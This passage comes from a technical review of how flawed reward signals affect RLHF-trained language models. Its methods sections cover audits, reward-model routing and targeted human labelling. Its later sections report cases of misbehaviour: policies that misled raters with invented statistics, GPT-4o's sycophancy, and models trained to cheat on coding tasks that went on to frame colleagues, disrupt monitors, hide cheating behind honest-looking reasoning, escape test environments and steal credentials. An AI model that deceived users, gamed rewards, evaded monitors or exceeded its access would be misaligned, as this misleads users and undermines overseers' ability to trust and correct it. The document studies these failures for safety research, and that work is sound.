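Rajput and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on the stronger model's replacements. The error rate among delivered answers stayed at about 3% when measured by the verifier, but varied between 14% and 32% when measured against the reference answers. No metric computed from the verifier's verdicts showed that the student was getting worse. This result comes from a single training run, reported in one preprint from a small company. It is some evidence that a system evaluated with its own verifier can miss a large decline. It isn't evidence that training moves a policy toward the verifier's blind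 spots, because part of the decline came from fine-tuning that broke the student's output format.

### Penalties, audits and retraining

Some of the reward model errors that policies exploit have high uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) lowered the reward for uncertain answers during PPO, and the policy kept improving for more than 950 steps, longer than with the other reward models tested. In one example, the policy trained on a standard reward model refused harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty still answered them. A very strong penalty kept the policy from learning at all. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar penalty, based on how far an answer lies from those of the fine-tuned starting model. Since lowering uncertain rewards delays reward hacking, an uncertainty rule would send at least some of the exploited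 answers to the stronger judge.

A penalty costs less than a second verdict, but it also discourages unusual answers that are good. With escalation, the strong judge can tell these from the bad ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward both when an ensemble of models disagrees and when human annotators do. Discounting for human disagreement makes sense because a score people disagree on deserves less trust. It would make less sense to escalate these cases, since the developer would be paying for a verdict on a question with no agreed answer.

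Neither method catches errors made with low uncertainty. To find them, a developer could also send the stronger judge a small random sample of the comparisons that the rule would not escalate. Cai and colleagues' random appeals already audit rejected answers this way. Xu and colleagues did not try this for confident comparisons, but some arithmetic gives a rough idea of what it could do.

Their batches contained 1,536 comparisons, of which about 1,250 stayed with the reward model at the highest escalation rate. Auditing 2% of those adds 25 calls to the stronger judge per batch. If an overrated kind of answer appears in 1% of the kept comparisons, the audits from one batch have a 22% chance of including it, and those from ten batches have a 92% chance. Noticing it is harder, because the two judges also disagree about ordinary pairs. If they normally disagree on 15%, then 250 audits measure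 that rate only to within about 4 points. The overrated kind of answer would have to spread to several percent of comparisons before the disagreement rate revealed it, though someone who read the disagreements might spot it sooner.

Audits also correct the reward directly, and this takes more of them. Suppose the reward model favours a bad answer by a gap of x, and the strong judge sees a random share q of such comparisons and returns a gap of −2. The average gap is (1−q)x − 2q, which turns against the bad answer once

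$$q > \frac{x}{x+2}$$

Auditing 9% of comparisons is enough for a small error of x = 0.2, but x = 1 requires auditing 33% and x = 2 requires half. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that using an accurate verifier on every second step prevented collapse, but using it on every tenth did not. A 2% audit can therefore warn the developer of a large exploit, but it won't stop the policy from learning the exploit unless the developer acts on the warning.

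Xu and colleagues suggest adding the escalated pairs to the reward model's training data, or sending the most uncertain ones to human annotators, but they tested neither. Retraining on escalated pairs should improve the reward model where it was already uncertain. Errors that the rule never flagged would get no new labels, so retraining would fix them only if the new data happened to generalise to them. Rajput and colleagues make the same argument about their student model. On the hard problems, 39% of its solutions were wrong and GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of those, so about 16% of its solutions to these problems were errors that never became training examples. Their theory predicts that the error rate would stop falling near such a level, but they could not confirm this with real models because fine-tuning made every student worse.

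Adding the audited comparisons to the training data would close part of this gap, because a random sample contains confident errors in proportion to how often the policy triggers them. At 25 audits per batch, a run as short as Xu and colleagues' would collect about 1,900 audited comparisons, compared with the 6,766 pairs initially used to train their reward model.

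## Dividing judgments among reward models, people and machines

Escalation assumes that one judge is more accurate and more expensive than the other. Developers also choose between judges when neither is always the better choice. Several reward models of similar price may each do best on a different kind of request, and people may be far more accurate than a language model on some comparisons but hardly better on others. In tests so far, policies trained by choosing among similar reward models scored about a point or two higher than those trained with the best single one. The savings from choosing which labels to buy from people, and when, were a much larger benefit, but those experiments used a simulator or a corrected dataset in place of people.

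### Choosing among similar reward models

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines while paying for every try. The method picks one of four reward models for each batch of prompts. The policy trains with DPO on that reward model's preferences between the policy's own answers, and the result updates the estimate of how useful that reward model is for such prompts. Rarely tried reward models get a bonus so that the method keeps exploring.

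*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2026) presents BayesianRouter, which chooses a reward model separately for each comparison and starts with some knowledge of each model's strengths. Wu and Lu first ran four small reward models on 50,402 comparisons with known preferences and recorded which models got each one right. They then trained a router that turns a prompt and two answers into a list of features, h, and learns a list of weights, w, for each reward model. The product h·w is higher for models that tend to be right about such comparisons.

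During policy training, the router gives each w a normal distribution centred on the value learned beforehand. For every comparison, it draws a random w for each reward model and uses the model with the highest h·w, which is called Thompson sampling. Suppose one model's estimate is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another's is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The router picks the second model about 40% of the time, so it keeps testing that model until the estimate becomes more certain.

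The feedback that updates these estimates comes from the policy's own training loss, as it does in LASER. For one comparison, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

The term m measures how far training has already moved the policy towards the answer that the reward model prefers, relative to the other answer. A lower loss counts as better feedback for the reward model, so the feedback measures agreement with the policy, not accuracy. Suppose training has raised the probability of answer A relative to B by a factor of 2.7. Then m is 1 for a reward model that picks A and −1 for one that picks B. With β = 1, as in Wu and Lu's runs, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31 respectively. The reward model that picks A gets better feedback even if A is flattery that the policy learned by mistake.

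Wu and Lu acknowledge that this could favour "easy" reward models. They argue that a flawed model keeps a low loss only on a narrow range of answers, and that the policy soon leaves this range because the router keeps trying other reward models. They also argue that good reward models are more consistent and so give lower losses over time.

They also tested the router's accuracy directly by replaying 2,939 comparisons from RewardBench 2 with known answers, leaving out those that all four models got wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the labels in this replay, followed by results from separate full training runs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure wins against the starting policy, judged by GPT-4, and GSM8K measures accuracy on school mathematics.

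| Source of the labels | Label accuracy in the replay | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 84.5% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| LASER | 85.5% | 60.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.6% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 74.2% |
| Best single reward model | 87.7% | 61.9% | 64.8% | 74.2% |
| Router with online feedback only | 85.7% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 74.4% |
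| Router with prior knowledge only | 87.9% | 61.6% | 64.4% | 74.7% |
| BayesianRouter (both) | 88.2% | 63.2% | 66.2% | 75.7% |

Online feedback without prior knowledge made the labels only 1.2 points more accurate than choosing at random. Adding online feedback to prior knowledge raised accuracy by 0.3 points, or about nine comparisons. So nearly all of the router's accuracy came from the labelled comparisons it learned from beforehand.

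Policies trained with BayesianRouter scored 1.7 to 3.8 points higher on these three benchmarks than those trained with LASER, and 1.4 to 2.8 points higher than those trained with majority voting. They also beat policies trained with an ensemble that gives less weight to comparisons on which the reward models disagree. Their lead over policies trained with the best single reward model was about 1.4 points on each benchmark, which is 7 of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and 19 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but BayesianRouter also came first on the two other benchmarks Wu and Lu used. The best single reward model was also the most accurate of the four in the replay, so a developer could probably have identified it with an ordinary benchmark.

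LASER did worse than that single model on all five benchmarks, which conflicts with its original results. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that LASER averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests, compared with 74.9% for the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench and 73.7% for averaging all four models' scores. Wu and Lu found that LASER's selection rule often settled on one reward model after a few batches. That would do little harm if the model were good, so LASER's success may depend on which models are in the pool.

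Prior knowledge also helped much less on unfamiliar data. On new comparisons from one of the router's training datasets, its labels were 90.3% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, its lead was only 0.3 points. An online run resembles RewardBench 2 more closely, because the policy keeps producing answers unlike those in the router's training data.

Routing uses one reward model per comparison, while voting uses all of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, training with averaged scores took twice as long as training with LASER. But routing still requires every model to be ready for use. When Wu and Lu expanded their pool to eight reward models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, the pool occupied seven of their eight GPUs and left one for training the policy. Their router also ignores the price of each judgment, so it would pick an expensive model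 over a cheap one for a tiny expected improvement.

### Which comparisons people should label

People and language models differ much more in price. By the estimates given earlier, a human comparison costs about 11 times as much as one made by GPT-4, so a developer who wants human judgment usually has to decide which comparisons need it.

In *RLTHF*, GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on these labels. If the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose much higher than the other, the label is probably right. If it scores the other answer much higher, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, and the method flips it automatically. People label the next group of pairs, where the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o less strongly.

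The reward model then trains again on a cleaner dataset, which includes each human label four times and leaves out the AI labels judged least reliable. The researchers repeat the process for several rounds on a random quarter of the data, and the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. They tested the method on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). People supplied 6% of the labels for HH-RLHF, or about 9,700, and 7% for TL;DR.

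The improvement was large when measured on reward models alone. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and the reward model trained with targeted human labels reached 89.6%. The same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about 1 point. Correcting 6% of the labels can directly raise a dataset's accuracy by at most 6 points. Most of the 15-point gain must therefore have come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs, which works only if GPT-4o's mistakes follow a pattern.

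How the researchers used the human labels mattered as much as which ones they bought. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the researchers did not repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful AI labels, because the few human corrections had little effect among so many wrong labels.

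The researchers also trained policies with DPO on the finished datasets. The next table shows the share of comparisons each policy won against its starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people where targeted | 58.1% | 62.3% |
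| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted human labels produced better policies than all-human labels on both datasets. The policies improved less than reward model accuracy did, especially on TL;DR, where the final reward model was about 11 points more accurate than GPT-4o but the policy's win rate rose by only 3 points.

The experiment doesn't show that 6% of ordinary human labels can replace the rest, because the "human" labels, including the targeted ones, came from the corrected dataset described earlier, in which 20–25% of labels were flipped to match a reward model. The correction probably removed many preferences that a reward model finds hard to learn, which would make it easier to infer the rest from 6% of the labels. Real annotators would also make mistakes on some of the difficult pairs the method sends them, and the method would repeat those mistakes four times in the training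 data.

The selection rule shares a weakness with escalation by uncertainty. If GPT-4o consistently labels padded answers as better, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the two agree strongly on the wrong label. People see fewer than 0.1% of the pairs on which they agree strongly, as a check that GPT-4o is broadly performing the task correctly. The policies were trained offline, so they could not exploit any remaining errors.

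### When to buy labels during training

In an online run, the developer can also decide whether to buy a label at all. Theorists describe the cost of learning by its *regret*, the total amount by which the answers given during training fall short of the best policy's. With a price on each label, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{regret} + c \times \text{labels bought}$$

where c converts the price of a label into units of reward. A cheap label is worth buying even if it improves later answers only slightly, while an expensive one has to improve them more.

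*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) minimises regret and the number of labels as two separate goals, without setting a price on labels. The developer trades one against the other by choosing a threshold. The algorithm keeps a distribution over the reward functions that fit the labels so far. For a new pair of answers, it computes how much two reward functions drawn from this distribution differ, on average, in the gap they give between the answers, and it requests a label only if that difference exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If one function puts the gap at 1.5 and another at −0.5, they differ by 2, and the algorithm requests a label. If both put the gap near 0, it requests none, since people would probably be split.

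Wu and Sun prove that this gives a nearly optimal trade-off in a simplified setting where rewards are linear in known features. They also suggest comparing an answer from the current policy with one from an older policy, because as the policy becomes more predictable, two answers from the same version tend to be alike, and a preference between them gives little information for training the reward model.

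Reducing a reward model's uncertainty doesn't always improve the policy, though. If the model predicts with high confidence that A is the best answer but is uncertain whether C is better than D, a label comparing C and D won't help. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore direct labels to the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified model with a fixed set of possible answers, they prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power (β+1)/(β+2), where β sets the balance between seeking reward and staying close to familiar answers. At β = 1, this bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds increases eightfold.

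The largest recent test on language models comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one preference label per prompt. They compared four arrangements:

- The offline version collects all labels on the starting policy's answers, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
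- The periodic version collects 25,600 labels at a time from the latest policy and retrains both models from scratch after each round.
- The online version updates both models after every 64 labels.
- The last version also updates after every 64 labels, but chooses the pair of answers whose label should be most informative.

To choose a pair, the last version samples 16 answers to the prompt, which form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, which increase its size by less than 5%. Each network predicts the probability that one answer in a pair will win, and the algorithm selects for judgment the pair on which these predictions vary most. The variance is 0.16 if half of the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, and zero if all predict 50%. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and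 "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With this method, fewer than 20,000 labels produced a policy as good as one trained offline with 200,000. At 67 cents per comparison, that would cut the cost of labels from about $134,000 to $13,400. Asghari and colleagues credit both the frequent updates and the choice of pairs. They put the savings from earlier methods at two- to fivefold. They measured the result on trained policies, whereas an earlier study by Dwaracherla and colleagues improved the reward model but left the policy fixed.

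Earlier online methods got much worse after a certain number of batches, so frequent updates required another change. Asghari and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly raises the probability of both answers in a pair. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented it, but produced worse policies.

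The experiment simulated human labellers with a reward model that was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model also graded the trained policies. The results are therefore good evidence that a 9-billion-parameter reward model can learn a much larger judge's preferences from few labels. They don't show whether people would prefer the resulting policy, because the policy would score well for anything that the larger model overrates.

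Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels would match offline training on 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted each method's win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. For the saving to grow from about tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million, b has to be roughly twice as large for their method as for offline training. The offline curve would also have to keep its shape up to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had prompts. The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the thousandfold one depends entirely on this extrapolation.

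Real annotators would also slow the run. Buying 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and if people needed an hour for each, the training hardware would sit idle for 13 days. Larger batches would reduce the idle time but leave the reward model out of date for longer. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a similar compromise, in which the algorithm updates less often to reduce the work for annotators.

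### Dividing 10,000 dollars

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend on labels, and a human label costs $1 while an AI label costs 1 cent. These prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The developer could buy 10,000 human labels, 1 million AI labels or some mixture.

If errors are random, the accuracy of each label determines how to divide the judgments. A label that is right with probability a has a Youden index of J = 2a − 1, and when comparisons are close, the number of labels needed to average out the noise is proportional to 1/J². One human label therefore provides as much information as (J_human/J_AI)² AI labels. The table assumes that people are right 90% of the time.

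| AI accuracy | AI labels worth one human label | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.3 | AI labels |
| 75% | 2.6 | AI labels |
| 60% | 16 | AI labels |
| 54% | 100 | Either |
| 52% | 400 | Human labels |
| Below 50% | No number is enough | Human labels |

Human labels cost 100 times as much as AI labels, so they are the better purchase only where the AI is right less than 54% of the time. If the errors are random, even a 30-point gap in accuracy doesn't justify paying for human labels. But an AI labeller that does well overall can still be right less than 54% of the time on one kind of comparison, where more AI labels help little or make the reward model worse.

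Suppose a tenth of the comparisons are "style traps", in which the worse answer has a more attractive style, and the AI is right on 20% of these and 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 74%, close to GPT-4o's on HH-RLHF. The next table compares four ways to spend the budget, with the labels on ordinary comparisons converted to the number of human labels that would carry the same information. In the two mixtures, the AI labels 100,000 pairs for $1,000, and people then replace 9,000 of those labels.

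| Purchase | Ordinary comparisons: worth in human labels | Style traps: share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 AI labels | 506,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 human labels | 9,000 | 90% |
| AI labels, with human labels at random | 54,000 | 26% |
| AI labels, with human labels on style traps | 51,000 | 83% |

If humans label a random sample of comparisons, three-quarters of the labels on style traps are still wrong, so the reward model would learn to prefer the worse answers in those comparisons. This may be why random human labels helped so little in *RLTHF*. With targeting, most labels are right for both kinds of comparison. If the developer also discarded the remaining AI labels on style traps, a few hundred human labels might be enough to teach the reward model the right preference on them, and most of the 9,000 dollars could be spent elsewhere.

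The mixture includes 900,000 fewer AI labels, but those would add relatively little. On Aouad and colleagues' curve for the benefit of additional labels, going from 100,000 to 1 million AI labels costs 9,000 dollars and helps slightly less than going from 10,000 to 100,000, which costs 900 dollars. If the AI's errors (26% of its labels) were spread randomly over all comparisons, there would be no style traps to correct, and spending everything on AI labels would be best. The best split therefore depends on where the AI labeller makes its errors as well as on its overall accuracy.

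To find out which case applies, the developer could first spend 300 dollars on human labels for a random sample. In the example, people and the AI would agree on about 200 of the 270 ordinary pairs but only 8 of the 30 style traps. Someone would still have to notice what the disagreements have in common.

The assumption that people are right 90% of the time also needs checking. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that unmonitored annotators tend to save effort by answering at random. If 30% of the human labels were random, their accuracy would fall to 78% and each would be about half as useful. Checking is difficult because annotators can legitimately prefer different answers, so there is often no true label to compare theirs with.

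Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, instead include the rater's competence in the model that learns from the labels. One parameter describes how deliberately the rater chooses, and another how closely the rater's idea of a good answer matches the true reward. More labels from the same rater can average out careless errors, but they can't correct a mistaken idea of a good answer.

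## What weak reward signals did with human raters and in deployed models

Policies trained on flawed rewards have misled human raters, flattered ChatGPT users and cheated on coding tasks. The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is much stronger in some of these cases than in others. In the experiment with human raters and in a replication of Anthropic's work on cheating, researchers also trained policies on a sound reward for comparison. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own products lacks such a comparison.

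### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to spot, using two tasks with known right answers. In question answering, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In programming, the policy wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run their own tests. The raters were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten students who knew Python, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

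The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three rewards. They trained one reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on judgments that people had made of similar arguments without a time limit. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated how the raters checked programs, and it correlated with their verdicts almost as well (0.59) as the raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63).

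| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained policies' answers more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the policy trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares mistakes on the same questions. With the second reward, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

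The trained policies made more convincing mistakes. Before training, a policy might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it kept to one side and supported it with invented statistics or selected quotations. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and they passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the program from before training failed at least one of the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

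The reward is very probably the cause. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness, and those policies gave more right answers and misled raters far less often when their answers were wrong, so PPO alone doesn't explain the result. Rater carelessness doesn't explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

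The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, so a rater would have to read at about five times normal speed to finish one in three minutes. Raters therefore had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. More careful labels did not solve the problem during training. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points with the reward model based on untimed judgments and by 23.5 with the one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

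The true reward for questions was expensive because three to five people, with no time limit, determined the right answer to each one. But that label could then score any number of the policy's answers. When a task has a definite answer, careful labels for each question may therefore cost less over a long training run than quick judgments of every answer.

These policies started from Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are now several generations old, and there seems to be no direct replication with human raters. The closest later result is in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), where RLHF increased the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Misleading language also increased; on political questions, for example, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The experiment compares a model before and after RLHF, so it can't separate the effect of a flawed reward from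 the effect of training in general.

### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering GPT-4o

User ratings cost a developer almost nothing and come from the people the model is supposed to help. In April 2025, OpenAI used them as an additional reward in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released on April 24 and 25, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

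OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

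Changes to a reward signal can each pass a separate test but fail in combination. Suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 0.25 above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.1 in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.15, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and training starts to reinforce it.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

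- Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery. The company released the update despite their doubts because the users' response was positive.

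The user trial was a particularly weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model does better both in training and in the trial. The same problem arises when a gold judge shares the training judge's errors.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. These changes concern testing and release, and the longer account does not state whether user ratings would remain part of the reward.

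OpenAI's account makes it plausible that the thumbs-up reward contributed, but does not show that it was the cause. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and did not report training the same update without the new reward. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the improvement that followed doesn't show which change was responsible.

### A verbal habit traced to one reward

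OpenAI found better evidence for a much less serious fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for following the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles ChatGPT users could choose.

That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with the words higher. This comparison directly measures the judge's bias, and OpenAI did not report such a measurement for the thumbs-up reward.

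The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A biased reward can thus affect later models that never train on it, if they are fine-tuned on answers it helped to produce.

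OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It did not report a run that differed only in this reward, but the measured bias and its concentration in one personality are strong evidence that the reward caused the habit. The habit was unusually easy to trace because a program can count uses of "goblin", while flattery has no such marker. Even so, OpenAI first noticed the increase in November and did not find the cause until after it had released GPT-5.4, months later.

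### Misalignment after cheating on coding tasks

A faulty reward might also teach a policy something more general than a verbal habit. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the effects.

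Anthropic's study shows what can follow once a model has information about a cheat and is rewarded for using it, but not how often an ordinary training run would get that far, because the researchers supplied the cheats. They either described them in the prompt or first trained the model on artificial documents about them, such as invented articles and blog posts. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on production coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any test could fail.

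In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether the result holds for other models. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO. For comparison, they trained some models the same way but with the cheats disabled, which amounts to using a better verifier.

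When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When the models instead trained on about 70,000 artificial documents, only the two Olmo models did. The table shows how often these two then misbehaved on two of the tests. The average comes from Anthropic's set of tests, with changes to the scoring.

| Olmo model trained on documents | Average over all tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
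|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

For the 32B model, the average was significantly higher than in the comparison run without cheats. The result for the 7B model was less clear because its comparison run also drifted towards misbehaviour. Much of the average comes from a single test, framing a colleague, which accounts for 84% of it in the first 7B run. The averages are also lower than the individual results suggest, because they equal the sum of the four reported rates divided by six. Anthropic's set had six tests, and Golechha and colleagues dropped two, which seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the 12.8% average to 19%.

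The documents themselves might cause part of the effect. Two of the four models, including the 32B Olmo, already misbehaved more after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had found no such increase in its own model. The comparison run partly controls for this, since it shows how much misbehaviour remains when the same training offers no chance to cheat.

Another objection is that the tests may mismeasure misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's graders counted confused text, evasive answers or philosophical discussion as misaligned when open models produced them, so they replaced these graders with a stricter one. Telling a model that it was being evaluated also seemed to reduce misbehaviour more than asking it to behave well did, although that check covered only two models. Low rates of misalignment on such tests may therefore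 be partly due to models detecting that they are being tested.

Researchers have tried two main remedies besides repairing the tasks, ordinary RLHF and *inoculation prompting*. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that ordinary RLHF removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem solved. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but because it is then following instructions, it may not learn to disregard what people want. Rogero calls this the more successful remedy, though he notes that it has known gaps and nobody fully understands why it works.

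The replication by Golechha and colleagues didn't reproduce the clear benefit that Anthropic reported from inoculation prompts. They trained the 7B Olmo model once with each of six prompts, and it learned to cheat every time. In tests, the highest rates of framing a colleague and of disrupting a monitor both came from runs with inoculation prompts, but a single run per prompt can't show that those prompts made things worse.

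At strengths up to 0.02, the KL penalty usually did not prevent cheating, but it often changed the models' written reasoning, so that they wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. Golechha and colleagues had too few runs to be sure that the penalty caused this change. If it did, a penalty meant to limit reward hacking could make the hacking harder for people to notice.

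### Faulty graders in production training

Developers have also described errors in the rewards for their own products, though outsiders can't check most of these accounts. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to pile disclaimers onto its answers, which raised a reward meant to encourage honesty. This alignment reward failed in the same way as other rewards, because the grader could recognise caveats more easily than honesty.

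By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, ranging from rewards that a model could cheat to broken tasks. It required every repaired task to pass a new review before returning to training. In some cases, a human reviewer had dismissed a correct warning from an automated monitor, so the faulty task stayed in use.

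*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports how often two models cheated on coding problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. Mythos Preview's lower rates may reflect better rewards, but the two models differ in many other ways.

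Anthropic then tested what faulty tasks do when nobody removes them. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations based on recent incidents, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The original model never made such an attack. The trained model seemed aligned in tests without an obvious grader, so ordinary tests of behaviour would probably have missed the change.

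This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than Anthropic's account of its products, and the model trained on real production tasks instead of artificial documents about cheating. But all 80 tasks were open to cheating, whereas Anthropic found faults of any kind in little more than a tenth of its production tasks, so it is hard to infer what a small share of exploitable tasks would do. The starting model is also an imperfect comparison, because the trained model had more reinforcement learning as well as worse rewards. Training another copy of the starting model for equally long on repaired versions of the tasks would separate the effects of the two.

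Anthropic's later investigation only partly supports its suspicion that faulty tasks had contributed to the real incidents. In an assessment of four incidents, Anthropic writes that the models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to complete a task. It found no single cause in training for the first problem. Reasoning that disregarded such evidence did appear in training, but it did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on. This counts against the rewards having directly encouraged that reasoning, but leaves open whether they encouraged the willingness to do harm.

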